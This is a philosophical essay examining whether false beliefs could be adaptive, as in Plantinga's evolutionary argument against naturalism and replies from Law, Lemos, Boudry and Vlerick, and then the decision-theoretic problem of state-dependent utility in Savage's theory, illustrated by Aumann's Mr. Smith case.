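Perception is more complicated because, as Law points out, its errors can be random or systematic. Suppose that when you face a tiger, you sometimes think nothing is there and at other times think it is a rabbit, a chair or a side of beef. No desire would make you run on all these occasions and still behave sensibly around real chairs and real beef. But if you always take tigers for rabbits, a strong desire to run away from rabbits will make you run from tigers.

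Running away is a very simple response, but Law's next example involves cooperation. The only food lies at the end of a narrow ledge with a poisonous snake on it. One team member has to distract the snake while another crawls along the ledge and leaps over the snake at exactly the right moment. Everyone in the team must have mostly false beliefs about where they are and what is around them, yet these beliefs and their inborn desires must lead them to coordinate these actions.

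Law tries to construct such beliefs for the one who fetches the food. Perhaps you see a white line instead of a ledge, and at the far end a little man with a "tickle stick". You think he will let you have the stick if you follow the line carefully, jump after fifteen seconds and then reach down. You want to be tickled, and you believe the best way to get tickled is to eat the stick. You will then cross the ledge, clear the snake and eat the food. Law admits that this might work, although he still has nobody to distract the snake. But suppose that next time the food is across a chasm, and the team can reach it only by laying a tree trunk over the gap. If you still see a white line and a little man, you will walk over the edge.

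Law concludes only that it is not clear that any set of desires would make such a faculty work in general. He is right to be cautious, because he says that he tried to imagine a suitable faculty and failed, and failing to imagine something is about as weak a guide to what could evolve as succeeding, which is what Plantinga relied on. Law's case against systematic errors of perception is therefore weaker than his case against counter-induction, where anyone can follow the steps and see where they fail.

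The tickle stick fails at the chasm because the false belief specifies only one fixed series of movements. A better attempt would need a faculty that misrepresented a ledge as one thing and a chasm as another, but got the widths, distances and timing right in each case. The more situations it could handle, the more accurately it would have to represent how things are arranged, until its remaining errors would mostly be about what those things are.

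Law suggests that if a species had reliable reasoning and memory, its members might notice that one of their senses regularly misled them and adjust their beliefs to allow for it. The faulty sense would then not give them mostly false beliefs. Similarly, people who see a straight stick that looks bent in water don't usually believe that it is bent.

### False alarms

A false alarm can be useful without any strange desire or second mistake, as when Paul runs from every rustling bush. Lemos imagines a species of bird whose members believe danger is present whenever they hear a noise other than birdsong, and fly away each time. Most noises are harmless, so most of these beliefs are false. But the birds do well as long as they get enough quiet to eat and mate, and they always flee from a predator they can hear.

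The birds' error is also safe in new places, since a bird that flees every noise will flee from a predator it has never met. By contrast, in the story where Paul wants to pet the tiger, his belief that it is friendly would get him killed if he stopped believing that running is how to pet a tiger.

The birds' faculty is still unreliable. To adapt an example from Marques Segundo, they are like a watchman who arrests everybody and so never lets a wanted criminal pass.

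Lemos considers the birds as an objection that Plantinga might raise, and answers it with a story about competition. In the story, some early humans run from every noise, and a mutation then gives others a better way to tell when they are in danger. While the first group runs in terror, the second stays and gets more food, better shelter and perhaps better mates.

Whether this is right depends on how many predators the better method misses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 noises come from a predator, that running away lowers fitness by 1 unit, and that staying when there is a predator lowers it by 100. A creature that runs from everything loses 1,000 units, and 950 of its 1,000 beliefs about danger are false. A more discriminating creature that runs from 95 of the harmless noises and 49 of the dangerous ones loses 144 units by running and 100 by missing one predator,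 or 244 in all. But if it recognized only 41 of the predators, it would lose 136 units by running and 900 by missing nine predators, a total of 1,036, which is slightly worse than running from everything. More true beliefs are an advantage here only if the creature doesn't miss too many predators.

Lemos also argues that our faculties can't be like the birds', because we plainly know many things. Plantinga would hardly accept this, since the dispute is about whether a naturalist is entitled to claim that we know them.

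It is also unclear what the birds believe. A bird that hears a harmless noise might falsely believe that a predator is there. Or it might correctly believe that there is a small chance of one, and fly away because being caught would be so much worse than missing a meal. The bird would leave at the same moment in either case. If it has the second belief, the false alarm involves a wasted flight but no false belief.

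### Wrong paths and wrong names

Ramsey explained why true beliefs are useful by comparing beliefs to "maps by which we steer", a phrase he took from the earlier British philosopher Frank Ramsey. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes the argument, the best explanation of why a creature finds food, avoids predators and spots mates is that it has accurate maps of where things are, how they are moving and what they are like. A hiker with a bad map may reach the next village by luck, but if a hiker finds her way across unfamiliar country for years, by many different routes, it is reasonable to think her map is good.

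Plantinga replied that Ramsey had confused two kinds of representation, indicators and beliefs. A thermometer indicates the temperature, and a brain structure that triggers sweating does something similar, but neither has beliefs. Plantinga also said that a football player dodging tacklers has no time to form beliefs about where they are. Nunley defends this reply, arguing that moving around successfully requires accurate indicators but not true beliefs.

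This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every successful animal must have true beliefs, but it is less convincing about creatures that use their beliefs to plan. A player swerving around a tackler may well be reacting to signals that never become beliefs. But someone who decides in the morning which valley to hunt in, and takes a different way home because the river has risen, is combining information about things he can't currently see. If he does this by consulting his beliefs, as the common-sense view allows, then accurate indicators of what is in front of him won't be enough. Researchers in machine learning have since proved theorems about what an agent must represent to succeed when its surroundings change.

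A change of situation, however, will expose some errors in a map and not others. Suppose the hiker's map shows a bridge where there is none. The error may do no harm today if she wants to go the other way, but sooner or later she will need to cross the river. Now suppose the map puts every path, bridge and slope in the right place but describes each hill as a sleeping giant. She will never get lost. When she wants a view, she will look for a giant to climb and find one where the map puts it.

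Like the missing bridge, most of the mistakes in this section misrepresent how things are connected or what will happen if someone acts in a certain way. Freddy's rock, B's beliefs about food and the white line on the ledge are all examples. A creature relies on beliefs of this kind when it does something new, so the argument from new situations is strong against such mistakes. It is much weaker against a mistake that is the same everywhere and leaves all the connections as they were.

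### Two replies on Plantinga's behalf

Plantinga left the argument from combinations of belief and desire out of a later paper, *Content and Natural Selection*, and Law wonders whether Plantinga had come to see its failings. Others still defend it, but the published replies to Law address a different argument, which Law developed after the one about faculties.

Law (2012), in *Plantinga’s Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, suggests that what a belief is about may depend partly on the behavior it tends to produce. In a draft of that argument, he imagines a desperately thirsty man in dry country whose only water is five miles to the south. Suppose that one of the man's beliefs, combined only with a strong desire for water, typically makes someone like him walk five miles south. Law says we can tell just by thinking about it that this is probably the belief that there is water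 five miles to the south, and very unlikely to be the belief that the water is to the north or that Paris is the capital of Bolivia. If so, selection for the state that sends thirsty people to water is also selection for a true belief, even if the content of the belief has no effect on their behavior.

The example works by fixing the man's desire. Once we know that he wants only water, we can infer a good deal about his beliefs from his walk. In the tiger stories the desire varies too, so Law would also have to show that a belief keeps its typical connections with behavior when someone has an unusual desire.

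Miller (2014), in *Response to Stephen Law on the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, objects that Law gives no reason to expect such links between belief and behavior if naturalism is true. He compares Law to a lawyer defending Liam, whom security cameras filmed at the scene of a robbery. The lawyer suggests that Liam may have an identical twin who has often committed similar crimes. A twin would explain the film perfectly, but without any evidence that the twin exists, the film still counts heavily against Liam.

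Miller also argues that the links are improbable. He thinks it less than 50 percent likely that any conceptual constraints of this sort exist, and if they do, he thinks they are at least as likely to favor false beliefs as true ones. So the chance that they favor true beliefs is at most one in four. A weaker version of Law's claim, that useful behavior makes true belief somewhat more likely, would be easier to accept. But Miller says that it might not raise the probability enough, because so many false systems of belief about tigers would have produced the same behavior.

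The comparison with the twin is only partly fair. Liam could either have a twin or not, whereas Law presents his link as part of what it is to have a belief about water. If Law is right, the link holds whether or not naturalism is true. Miller can reasonably ask Law to argue for this, since Law says only that such links seem to exist. But Miller's own estimate treats two possibilities as equally likely because they look symmetrical when stated, and they aren't equally plausible. If a constraint favored false beliefs, a thirsty man who walks south to a well would be more likely than not to think that the well isn't there.

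Miller assumes that many false systems would produce adaptive behavior, which the 2010 argument disputes. Many false systems would make Paul run from one tiger, but it is much harder to find one that would also keep him in the tree, take him to the hills and get him to hunt when he arrived.

In *Defeating Naturalism*, McNabb (2015) grants for the sake of argument that people may need some true beliefs to survive, but says that their metaphysical beliefs, such as those about God, free will and morality, could still be false. In his version of the story, Paul believes that he has free will and a moral duty to protect his large family, so he attacks the tiger while his children escape. The children survive whether or not free will or moral duty exists.

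Changing the situation won't expose errors like these, because few practical plans depend on whether the will is free. Lemos would answer that science and mathematics use refined versions of the reasoning methods that helped our ancestors find food, so their reliability should carry over. Nunley doubts that an animal correcting its beliefs about its surroundings is doing much the same thing as a scientist or a philosopher. B's failures give Lemos some support on the rules of inference, since a creature that reasoned forward about hunting and backward about everything else would presumably need some further mechanism to tell the two apart. But good rules don't guarantee true conclusions about free will if people start from wrong assumptions.

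McNabb also rewrites the story of the thirsty man. In the new version, the man believes that a jealous demigod has cursed humanity, and that the curse shrivels people's mouths and slowly kills them. He also believes that a kinder demigod has provided a magic potion that holds off the curse, and that it flows out of the ground five miles to the south. So he walks south and drinks.

Unlike the belief about the tickle stick, the man's belief that water is a potion would keep producing adaptive behavior in new situations. If the spring dried up and another appeared in the north, he would go north. He could carry potion in a gourd, dig for it, and trade it with his neighbors. He is mistaken about what water is and why he needs it, but he knows where it is and what happens to people who go without it. His mistake is like the giants on the hiker's map, and Law's 2010 argument does not rule it out.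 Law says he has not refuted Plantinga's claim that someone who built the idea that everything is conscious into every belief could be wrong about nearly everything and still behave adaptively.

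## The tribe that thinks everything is a witch: errors that never disturb behavior

In *Warranted Christian Belief*, Plantinga imagines a tribe whose members think everything around them is a witch or a demon. He uses it to answer the objection that false beliefs would stop producing adaptive behavior in new situations, since the tribe makes the same mistake about everything. Its members think an apple is a witch that is good to eat, and a tiger is a demon that will probably eat them if they give it a chance. Nearly all their beliefs are false, because there are no witches or demons, but they still eat the apple and run from the tiger.

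The tribe's members survive because they "ascribe the right properties to the right witches". They know which witches are sweet, which ones bite and where to find each one. They also cope when the situation changes. Where an ordinary person would think the river is too deep to cross and look for a bridge, they think the river witch is too deep to cross and look for a bridge witch.

Plantinga later gave Paul similar beliefs, such as that everything is conscious or that everything is alive. By itself, such a belief would add only one false belief to all the true ones Paul has about trees and tigers, so Plantinga also supposes that Paul can't think about a thing without thinking of it as conscious. Each of his beliefs then has the form "That so-and-so conscious being is such-and-such", and if trees and rivers aren't conscious, his beliefs about them are all false.

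### "The tree creature before me"

Plantinga gave the most careful version in his 2002 answer to Fales, which Lemos quotes. Some naturalists, including the biologist E. O. Wilson and the philosopher Michael Ruse, have argued that belief in God is false but adaptive. Plantinga therefore imagines a tribe who believe that God created everything except himself. They think of every object as a creature, meaning something God created, and can refer to objects only by descriptions such as "the tree creature before me" or "the tiger creature approaching me".

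Plantinga supposes that these descriptions work as the British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought all such descriptions do. On Russell's analysis, "the F is G" makes three claims: that there is at least one F, that there is at most one, and that it is G. In logical notation:

∃*x* (F*x* ∧ ∀*y* (F*y* → *y* = *x*) ∧ G*x*)

Plantinga's example is "The tallest man in Boston is wise", which means there is exactly one tallest man in Boston and he is wise. If two men tied for tallest, the sentence would be false even if both were wise.

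Now take one of the tribe's beliefs, "The tree creature before me is full of apple creatures". On Russell's analysis it makes these claims:

1. There is something before me that is a tree and that God created.
2. There is only one such thing.
3. It is full of apples that God created.

Suppose God does not exist and the believer is standing in front of a tree with ripe apples. The first claim is false, because there are no trees that God created. A belief that combines several claims is false if any of them is, so the whole belief is false, even though the tree is there and its apples are ripe. The same is true of every belief that starts with this kind of description.

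This result depends on Russell's analysis. Suppose a woman at a party says that the man in the navy coat is her uncle, but the coat is black. Many people would say she told the truth about her uncle and made a mistake about his coat. If the tribe's descriptions worked like hers, "The tiger creature approaching me is dangerous" would be a true belief about a tiger, held by someone who is wrong about where tigers come from.

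Whether all the tribe's beliefs are false also depends on their form. If God does not exist, there are no tiger creatures, so the belief that there is no tiger creature nearby is always true, even when a tiger is nearby. Plantinga avoids such cases by supposing that every belief the tribe has is about something picked out by a description. Its members would instead have to think that the meadow creature before them is empty of tiger creatures, which is false because there is no meadow creature. He can imagine such a tribe, but he has to specify a good deal about its grammar to make all its beliefs false.

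A neighboring tribe might also believe that God created everything, but be able to think simply that a tree has apples on it. One of its members could have 999 true beliefs about the valley, plus the belief that God created everything. If God does not exist, one of her 1,000 beliefs is false, while a member of Plantinga's tribe who knew the valley equally well could have 1,000 beliefs that were all false. The two would draw the same map and give a traveler the same directions. Plantinga measures reliability by the share of beliefs that are true, and that share falls from nearly all to none because his tribe includes the same mistake in every belief.

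### Why the mistake survives reasoning

Fales and Law argued that a false belief that is harmless in one situation will lead to dangerous conclusions in another. This objection doesn't apply to the tribe, because its members make the same mistake about everything. If an ordinary woman knows that the tree by the river is full of apples and that apples are good to eat, she can conclude that the tree is full of things good to eat. A woman from the tribe makes the same inference about tree creatures, river creatures and apple creatures. Her reasoning is just as valid, because validity depends on the form of an argument and not on what its words refer to. Her conclusion is false, but she still goes to the same tree.

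The inference could be much longer without doing any harm, because at each step she reaches the conclusion an ordinary person would, with the same false addition. Law's backward reasoner got into trouble because each of his inferences reversed the real connection between two things, which the tribe's mistake doesn't do.

Fales therefore went too far when he said that no effective procedure connects false beliefs to appropriate action. The tribe has one, ordinary valid reasoning, and it works because each of the tribe's false beliefs corresponds to a true belief that would lead to the same action.

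The tribe also doesn't need odd desires. Its members want apple creatures when they are hungry and want to avoid tiger creatures. These desires would serve them equally well if their beliefs were true, so natural selection would not have to produce a strange desire to make up for each strange belief.

The mistake must have few practical consequences, though. If the tribe thought that witches take revenge on anyone who eats them, its members might starve. If they thought that nobody may harm one of God's creatures, they might not defend their children from a tiger. Plantinga can choose a mistake without such effects, but the fewer effects it has, the harder it is to say why the tribe counts as believing it.

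### Witches in place of properties

One could also object that the tribe is not badly mistaken. Its members are right about which things are edible or dangerous, so their beliefs are loosely accurate, even if strictly false. Plantinga anticipates this objection in a footnote and changes the example to meet it.

In the new version, the tribe also thinks of a witch wherever we would think of a property. Where we say that an apple is red, they think it has a certain witch, whom we can call Griselda. Plantinga explains that anything with this witch is what we would call red. Other witches could take the place of sweetness and danger. Nothing can have a witch in the way that an apple has a color, so these beliefs could not be true even if witches existed. But a member of the tribe who wants red apples will look for apples they think have Griselda, and will find red ones.

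This makes the beliefs false even in the loose sense, but it is less clear that anyone could have them. People in the tribe think of Griselda when they see something red. They use the thought to find ripe apples, to avoid red berries that once made them ill, and to warn their children about those berries. A visitor learning their language would probably translate "has Griselda" as "is red". Plantinga needs a reason to say that they are really thinking of a witch, and their use of the thought doesn't provide one.

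### What early humans thought

Lemos accepts that people could do well with many false beliefs, but he doubts that our early ancestors thought as Plantinga's tribe does. They were mainly concerned with finding food and mates, avoiding danger and looking after their children. Lemos suggests that their beliefs were more like "That's food" or "That's dangerous". Someone who thinks "that's food" picks out an object without describing it as a creature or a witch, so her belief is true if the object is food. Lemos thinks the idea that God created something is too sophisticated for such early minds. He concludes that selection favored people who got these simple beliefs right, and that we inherited our faculties from them.

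Lemos considers the objection that faculties reliable in early humans might not be reliable today. Early humans never had to tell a package of candy from a package of pills, for example. He answers that people have to learn the difference, but they do so with the same basic ability to sort food from other things that their ancestors had.

Lemos has no direct evidence of what early humans thought, but his suggestion is plausible because the simpler belief seems to come first. A person has to be able to pick out trees before thinking of them as trees that God created. Fitelson and Sober apply their point about zebras to the belief "that is a witch-tree", which would be just as useful as "that is a tree" but may never have arisen as a variant. As with Law's creature that sees things in the wrong place, adding witches to a way of thinking that already worked would bring no obvious advantage.

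The tribe that believes in God does better on this last point than the tribe that believes in witches. If Wilson and Ruse are right, belief in God is useful in itself, so a tendency toward it could have spread. Plantinga also notes that religious belief is nearly universal. But most religious people, unlike his tribe, can think about things without thinking of them as God's creations. A Christian farmer may believe that God created her apple tree and still think simply that the tree needs pruning. If naturalism is true, the usefulness of religion might explain why people have some false beliefs, but it would not explain why anyone could think of a tree only as something God created.

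These replies make it unlikely that humans evolved to think as the tribe does, but they do not show that such a tribe would fail to survive.

### Whether any state could have any content

Boudry and Vlerick raise a different problem, about what gives a belief its content. Plantinga often argues that a brain state with the same physical properties but different content would have the same effects on nerves and muscles. He compares a belief to a ball that breaks a window. The ball may be a birthday present, but it would have broken the window even if it weren't. Boudry and Vlerick call this view "arbitrary content labelling", because it treats content as a label that could be attached to any brain state.

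They reply with the example of a calculator. Suppose someone switches the labels on the 3 and 4 keys. The wiring hasn't changed, so the calculator still adds correctly. A key stands for 3 because of how it is connected to the rest of the device, not because of the numeral printed on it. If you press the key now marked 4, then plus, then 1, the calculator will show 4, and you will soon realize that the labels are switched.

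Boudry and Vlerick think beliefs are similar. Suppose a man doesn't want a snake to bite him and knows that running away would help. If he makes no attempt to get away, we are probably wrong to say that he thinks the snake is dangerous. They admit that one can invent exceptions, such as a person whose internal compass is exactly reversed, who would walk south to reach water he thought was in the north.

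Law gives a more detailed account of how behavior might limit the content of a belief. He invents two contents, here called M and N, each with its own points system. A state has one of these contents if it scores at least 30 points in that content's system.

| Property of the state | Points toward M | Points toward N |
|---|---|---|
| A: causes a useful action | +20 | −12 |
| B: has no link to behavior | +15 | 0 |
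| C: causes another useful action | +20 | 0 |
| D: causes a harmful action | −12 | +20 |
| E: has no link to behavior | 0 | +15 |
| F: causes another harmful action | 0 | +20 |

Natural selection favors states with properties A and C and tends to eliminate those with D or F. A state with A and C but not D scores at least 40 points toward content M, so it has that content. A state with neither D nor F scores at most 15 points toward content N, so it can't have N. Selection has therefore favored M over N, although it acted only on behavior. Law doesn't have to assume that behavior fully determines content, since B and E also count.

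Similarly, the thirsty man's walk would count toward his belief having the content that there is water five miles south. Law adds that the man might have no idea of miles or of south, in which case he might believe only that there is water "thataway", but his belief would still be true.

Even if such links exist, they don't rule out Plantinga's tribe. If the thirsty man thought that a water witch lay five miles to the south, he would walk the same distance in the same direction, just as McNabb's man does for his potion. On the calculator, this would be like printing the word "witch" before the number on every key, which wouldn't cause anyone to get a wrong answer.

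"Witch" may be part of what the tribe believes or only part of the label. For Boudry and Vlerick, believing something means being prepared to act in certain ways, given one's desires and other beliefs. If thinking of things as witches made no difference to what the tribe would do or say in any situation, there would be little reason to call it a belief about witches. "This witch is good to eat" would just be the tribe's way of thinking "this is good to eat," which is true. This is a strong objection to the version with Griselda, because the tribe uses its thought of her just as we use our thought of red.

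This objection is much weaker against the tribe that believes in God. Its members might thank God for the apples, teach their children who created the tigers, and argue with a visitor who said that nobody created the river. This behavior would give us good reason to think they really believe in a creator, yet they could find food and escape from tigers as we do.

### Why a useful belief should be true

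Plantinga objects that naturalists can't explain how a belief's content causes behavior. They think a belief is a structure in the brain. If so, he argues, its physical properties seem to be enough to move the muscles, which leaves its content no role in causing behavior. He mentions "some valiant efforts" to solve this problem but doesn't think they look promising.

He also asks why the content should be true, even if it causes behavior. Fales had described a view on which a brain state represents a tree if trees cause it in the right way. In a passage Lemos quotes, Plantinga answers that a belief can be about a tree and still be false, as when someone thinks a beech is an elm.

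Plantinga grants, for the sake of argument, that having a certain content is just having certain physical properties. Those properties cause behavior, so the content does too. But they would cause the same behavior whether the belief was true or false, so he concludes that truth makes no difference to whether a belief is adaptive. He bases his even-chance estimate on this claim. He thinks the same is true if content is instead a new property that appears when a brain structure becomes complex enough.

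Boudry and Vlerick reply that this confuses what a belief makes someone do with whether doing it is useful. They give the example of an early human who believes a mushroom isn't poisonous. He will eat it whether he is right or wrong, as Plantinga says. But if he is wrong, eating it will harm him.

This answer is good for mushrooms but covers only part of what Plantinga's tribe believes. Suppose one member thinks, "The mushroom creature before me is safe to eat". She will eat the mushroom in all four of these cases.

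| | God created the mushroom | Nobody created it |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe | Her belief is true, and she gets a meal | Her belief is false, and she gets a meal |
| It is poisonous | Her belief is false, and the mushroom harms her | Her belief is false, and the mushroom harms her |

Her health depends only on whether the mushroom is safe. Boudry and Vlerick are therefore right that selection will favor people who can tell which mushrooms are safe. But if the mushroom is safe, her belief is true or false depending on whether God created it, and that has no effect on her health. Plantinga is right that the truth of that part of her belief makes no difference.

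### A real mistake about species

Boudry and Vlerick also describe a mistake like the tribe's that real people make. People tend to think that each species has a fixed essence and has always existed in its present form. This belief is useful because it lets them draw quick conclusions about animals. Someone who has seen one tiger attack can expect other tigers to be dangerous. But species change over time, and biologists since Darwin have regarded a species as a loose group of individuals that differ from one another.

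A hunter who believes in a permanent tiger essence is wrong about what makes every tiger a tiger, but he can track and escape tigers as well as any biologist could. People discovered this mistake by collecting and comparing evidence, including fossils, over a long time, not because it made them bad hunters. Boudry and Vlerick use the example to argue that science can correct mistaken ways of thinking that evolution has left us with. It also shows that practical success can be good evidence that people can tell tigers from deer without being good evidence that they understand what a species is.

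Similarly, if the members of Plantinga's tribe find ripe apples every autumn, even after a flood has moved the river and a fire has destroyed the nearest trees, an observer can be fairly sure that they have some way of tracking where the fruit is. Otherwise, their success would be a remarkable coincidence. But she can't tell from this whether they think an apple tree is a witch, something God created or just a tree. To find out, she would have to ask them, or watch what they do when they aren't looking for food.

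## Mr. Smith's bets: an exact trade-off between probability and utility

Plantinga had to choose his tribe's grammar carefully so that its members could be wrong about everything and still eat and run as we do. Decision theorists have a version of the problem that doesn't need an invented tribe. The two walkers with different expectations of rain agreed on one choice, whether to take an umbrella, but two agents with very different probabilities can make the same choice every time.

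In a letter dated 8 January 1971, the mathematician Robert Aumann described a case of this kind to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory it threatened. The letter was published in 1987 in a book by the economist Jacques Drèze. The philosopher Jean Baccelli develops the story as follows in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015).

Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she asks a decision theorist to offer him bets to find out what he thinks of her chances. He can choose between $100 if she lives and $100 if she dies. Suppose he puts the chance of her death at 0.6, and money would be worth only a third as much to him without her. The bet on her life then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100, or 40, and the bet on her death has one of 0.6 × 33.3, or 20, so he bets on her life even though he expects her to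 die. The usual conclusion from that choice, that he expects her to live, would be wrong.

### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage tried to derive a person's beliefs from choices alone. He considered preferences between acts, each of which has an outcome in every possible state of the world. He proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, we can assign probabilities to events and utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the act with the greater expected utility. He also proved that only one assignment of probabilities works. The utilities are unique too, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The economist David Kreps called the theorem "the crowning glory of choice theory". It seems to imply that anyone who obeys the axioms reveals exact degrees of belief by choosing.

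But the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. For Mr. Smith, $100 would have to be worth as much if his wife died as if she lived. An agent who values the same outcome differently in different states has a state-dependent utility function.

Two of Savage's axioms seem to exclude this. One requires that if Mr. Smith prefers $100 to nothing, he also prefers it supposing his wife dies, unless he is indifferent to everything in that case. The other requires that if he would rather stake $100 on one event than on another, he would also rather stake $9 on it. Baccelli tests these axioms on four ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death. In all four, *x* dollars have a utility of *x* if she lives.

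| How her death would affect Mr. Smith | Utility of *x* dollars if she dies | Chance he gives to her death | What his bets suggest about that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| He would become more cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | Different things at different stakes |
| He would turn against worldly goods | −*x* | 1/3 | It is lower than that of an impossible event |
| Nothing would matter to him | The same for every sum | 1/2 | It is 0 |
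| He would enjoy everything half as much | *x*/2 | 1/2 | It is 1/3 |

Suppose the cautious husband thinks there is a one in ten chance of a quick success, in which the surgeons finish within an hour and his wife lives. If the prize is $100, the expected utility of betting on quick success is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and that of betting on her death is 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is only $9, the expected utilities are 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. So he bets on quick success when the prize is large and on her death when it is small, and the decision theorist can't tell from these bets which he thinks is more likely.

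The husband who would turn against worldly goods if his wife died prefers a ticket that never pays to one that pays if she dies, because he wouldn't want the money. By Savage's method, this preference would mean that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event.

Both of these husbands break an axiom, so the decision theorist can see that something is wrong. The other two obey all the axioms. The devastated husband won't trade a cent he would receive if his wife lived for any prize he would receive if she died, so he bets exactly like someone certain that she will live. The downhearted husband values a dollar paid if she lives at 0.5 and a dollar paid if she dies at 0.25. If the decision theorist assumes that money is worth the same to him in either case, she will conclude that he thinks his wife is twice as likely to live as to die.

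None of these reactions seems irrational. Baccelli points out that the axiom about stakes requires a person to have the same attitude to risk whatever happens, which is convenient for measuring beliefs but is not necessary for rationality. Economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

### The trade-off in general

The downhearted husband is one instance of a rule that applies to anyone who maximizes expected utility. Suppose that an agent gives each state *s* a probability *p*(*s*), and that the outcome of act *a* in that state has utility *U*(*a*, *s*). Take any other probabilities *q* that are positive in the same states, and define new utilities:

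*V*(*a*, *s*) = *p*(*s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*) / *q*(*s*)

Multiplying both sides by *q*(*s*) gives:

*q*(*s*) × *V*(*a*, *s*) = *p*(*s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*)

These products are the same for both agents in every state, so every act has the same expected utility for both, and they will always make the same choices.

For example, worried Paul thinks the probability that the tiger is dangerous is 0.9, and calm Paul thinks it is 0.1. Calm Paul's utilities are nine times worried Paul's if the tiger is dangerous (0.9/0.1) and one-ninth of worried Paul's if it is harmless (0.1/0.9).

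| | Worried Paul, if it is dangerous | Worried Paul, if it is harmless | Calm Paul, if it is dangerous | Calm Paul, if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Utility of staying | −100 | 10 | −900 | 1.11 |
| Utility of fleeing | −1 | −1 | −9 | −0.11 |

For worried Paul, the expected utilities are:

staying: 0.9 × −100 + 0.1 × 10 = −89; fleeing: 0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × −1 = −1.

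For calm Paul, allowing for rounding, they are:

staying: 0.1 × −900 + 0.9 × 1.11 = −89; fleeing: 0.1 × −9 + 0.9 × −0.11 = −1.

Both men run. Unlike the Paul who takes the tiger for a starting signal, calm Paul will keep acting like worried Paul when the situation changes. Suppose both can also climb a tree. For worried Paul, climbing is worth −5 if the tiger is dangerous and −3 if it is harmless, which gives an expected utility of −4.8. For calm Paul, the utilities are −45 and −0.33, so the expected utility is also −4.8. Their expected utilities would match in the same way for any other act whose outcome depends on whether the tiger is dangerous.

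This exact match requires much more than a greater fear of tigers. Imagine a third man who, like calm Paul, puts the chance of danger at 0.1 and the utility of staying with a dangerous tiger at −900. His other utilities are the same as worried Paul's. Staying has an expected utility of −81 for him, so he runs too. But suppose the only way out is through a thicket of thorns, which has a utility of −85 for both him and worried Paul, whether or not the tiger is dangerous. Worried Paul will go through the thorns, because staying has an expected utility of −89 for him, but the third man will stay.

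Calm Paul goes through the thorns only because he minds them, and the effort of running, 81 times as much if the tiger is dangerous as if it is harmless. It is hard to see why anyone would feel this way about thorns. Mr. Smith's grief is much easier to understand, since losing his wife really could make every pleasure smaller. The trade-off always exists mathematically, but how seriously we should take it depends on whether the event could plausibly change the value of everything else by the same factor.

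### New evidence

After learning more about the tiger, calm Paul will still act like the other man, as long as both update by Bayes's theorem and agree on the likelihoods (how probable the evidence would be in each state).

Let *L*(*s*) be the likelihood of some evidence in state *s*. Worried Paul's new probability for *s* is *p*(*s*) × *L*(*s*) / *P*, where *P* is the overall probability he had given to the evidence. Calm Paul's is *q*(*s*) × *L*(*s*) / *Q*, where *Q* is the overall probability he had given to it. For any act, it follows that:

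calm Paul's new expected utility = (*P*/*Q*) × worried Paul's new expected utility

Since *P*/*Q* is positive and the same for every act, it can't change which act comes out best.

Suppose the tiger yawns and lies down, and both men think a dangerous tiger would do this with probability 0.1 and a harmless one with probability 0.9. Worried Paul's probability of danger falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Staying is now worth −45 to him and fleeing −1, so he still runs. Calm Paul's probability of danger falls from 0.1 to about 0.012. Staying is now worth −9.88 to him and fleeing −0.22, so he runs too. For both men, staying is 45 times as bad as fleeing. If the evidence continues to suggest that the tiger is harmless, they will both decide to stay at the same moment, when worried Paul's probability of danger falls below one in ten and calm Paul's falls below one in 730.

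If they disagreed about the likelihoods, new evidence could lead them to choose differently, unless their utilities also depended on whether the tiger yawned.

An observer can therefore predict what people will choose, before and after they learn something, without separating their probabilities from their utilities. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, generalize Savage's theory along these lines and find that Bayesian updating is still possible even though their theory starts with no probabilities. Some decision theorists are satisfied with this. Baccelli replies that it abandons the original aim of finding out what someone believes. Mrs. Smith wants her husband's opinion, not a prediction of his bets, so that she can decide whether to have the operation.

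### Dollars and yen

Assuming that outcomes have a constant value would rule out Calm Paul's odd utilities, but *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) showed that this assumption can be read in more than one way.

Suppose a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow, and an investor is indifferent between three tickets. The first pays one dollar if the rate is 100 yen, the second if it is 125, and the third if it is 150. If she values a dollar equally in all three cases, she must assign each a probability of 1/3.

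Someone else describes the same tickets in yen. The ticket for the lowest rate pays 100 yen, and the ticket for the highest pays 150. If a yen is worth the same to her in all three states, she must think the lowest rate is 1.5 times as likely as the highest, because she will accept a smaller prize on it.

| Yen to the dollar | Probability if a dollar has a constant value | Probability if a yen has a constant value |
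|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | .4054 |
| 125 | 1/3 | .3243 |
| 150 | 1/3 | .2703 |

The figures in the last column are 1/3 divided by each exchange rate, rescaled to add up to 1. Both sets of probabilities fit all her choices and satisfy Savage's axioms. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, notes that her probabilities seem to vary with the currency used to measure payments, though that choice is only a convention.

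If the investor lives in Ohio and American prices will be the same at all three exchange rates, then a dollar buys her the same groceries in each case, but a yen doesn't. The probabilities in dollars then seem to be the better guess. But this conclusion depends on where she shops and what she wants money for, which we can't learn from her bets alone.

### What choices still reveal

The trade-off can't reduce the probability of a state to zero if that state matters to an agent's choices. If worried Paul thinks there is even a small chance that the tiger is harmless, and cares what happens to him in that case, he will give up something for a benefit he would receive only in that case. Someone who thought the tiger couldn't be harmless would give up nothing for that benefit, since any utility multiplied by a probability of zero is zero.

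However, Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that the reverse is possible. If Paul were certain that the tiger was dangerous, an observer could still describe him as giving it an even chance of being harmless, but not caring what happens to him if it is. This is the devastated husband's case again. So if a state makes no difference to someone's choices, we can't tell whether he thinks it impossible or is indifferent to everything that might happen in it. If it does make a difference, all we can conclude about its probability is that it isn't zero.

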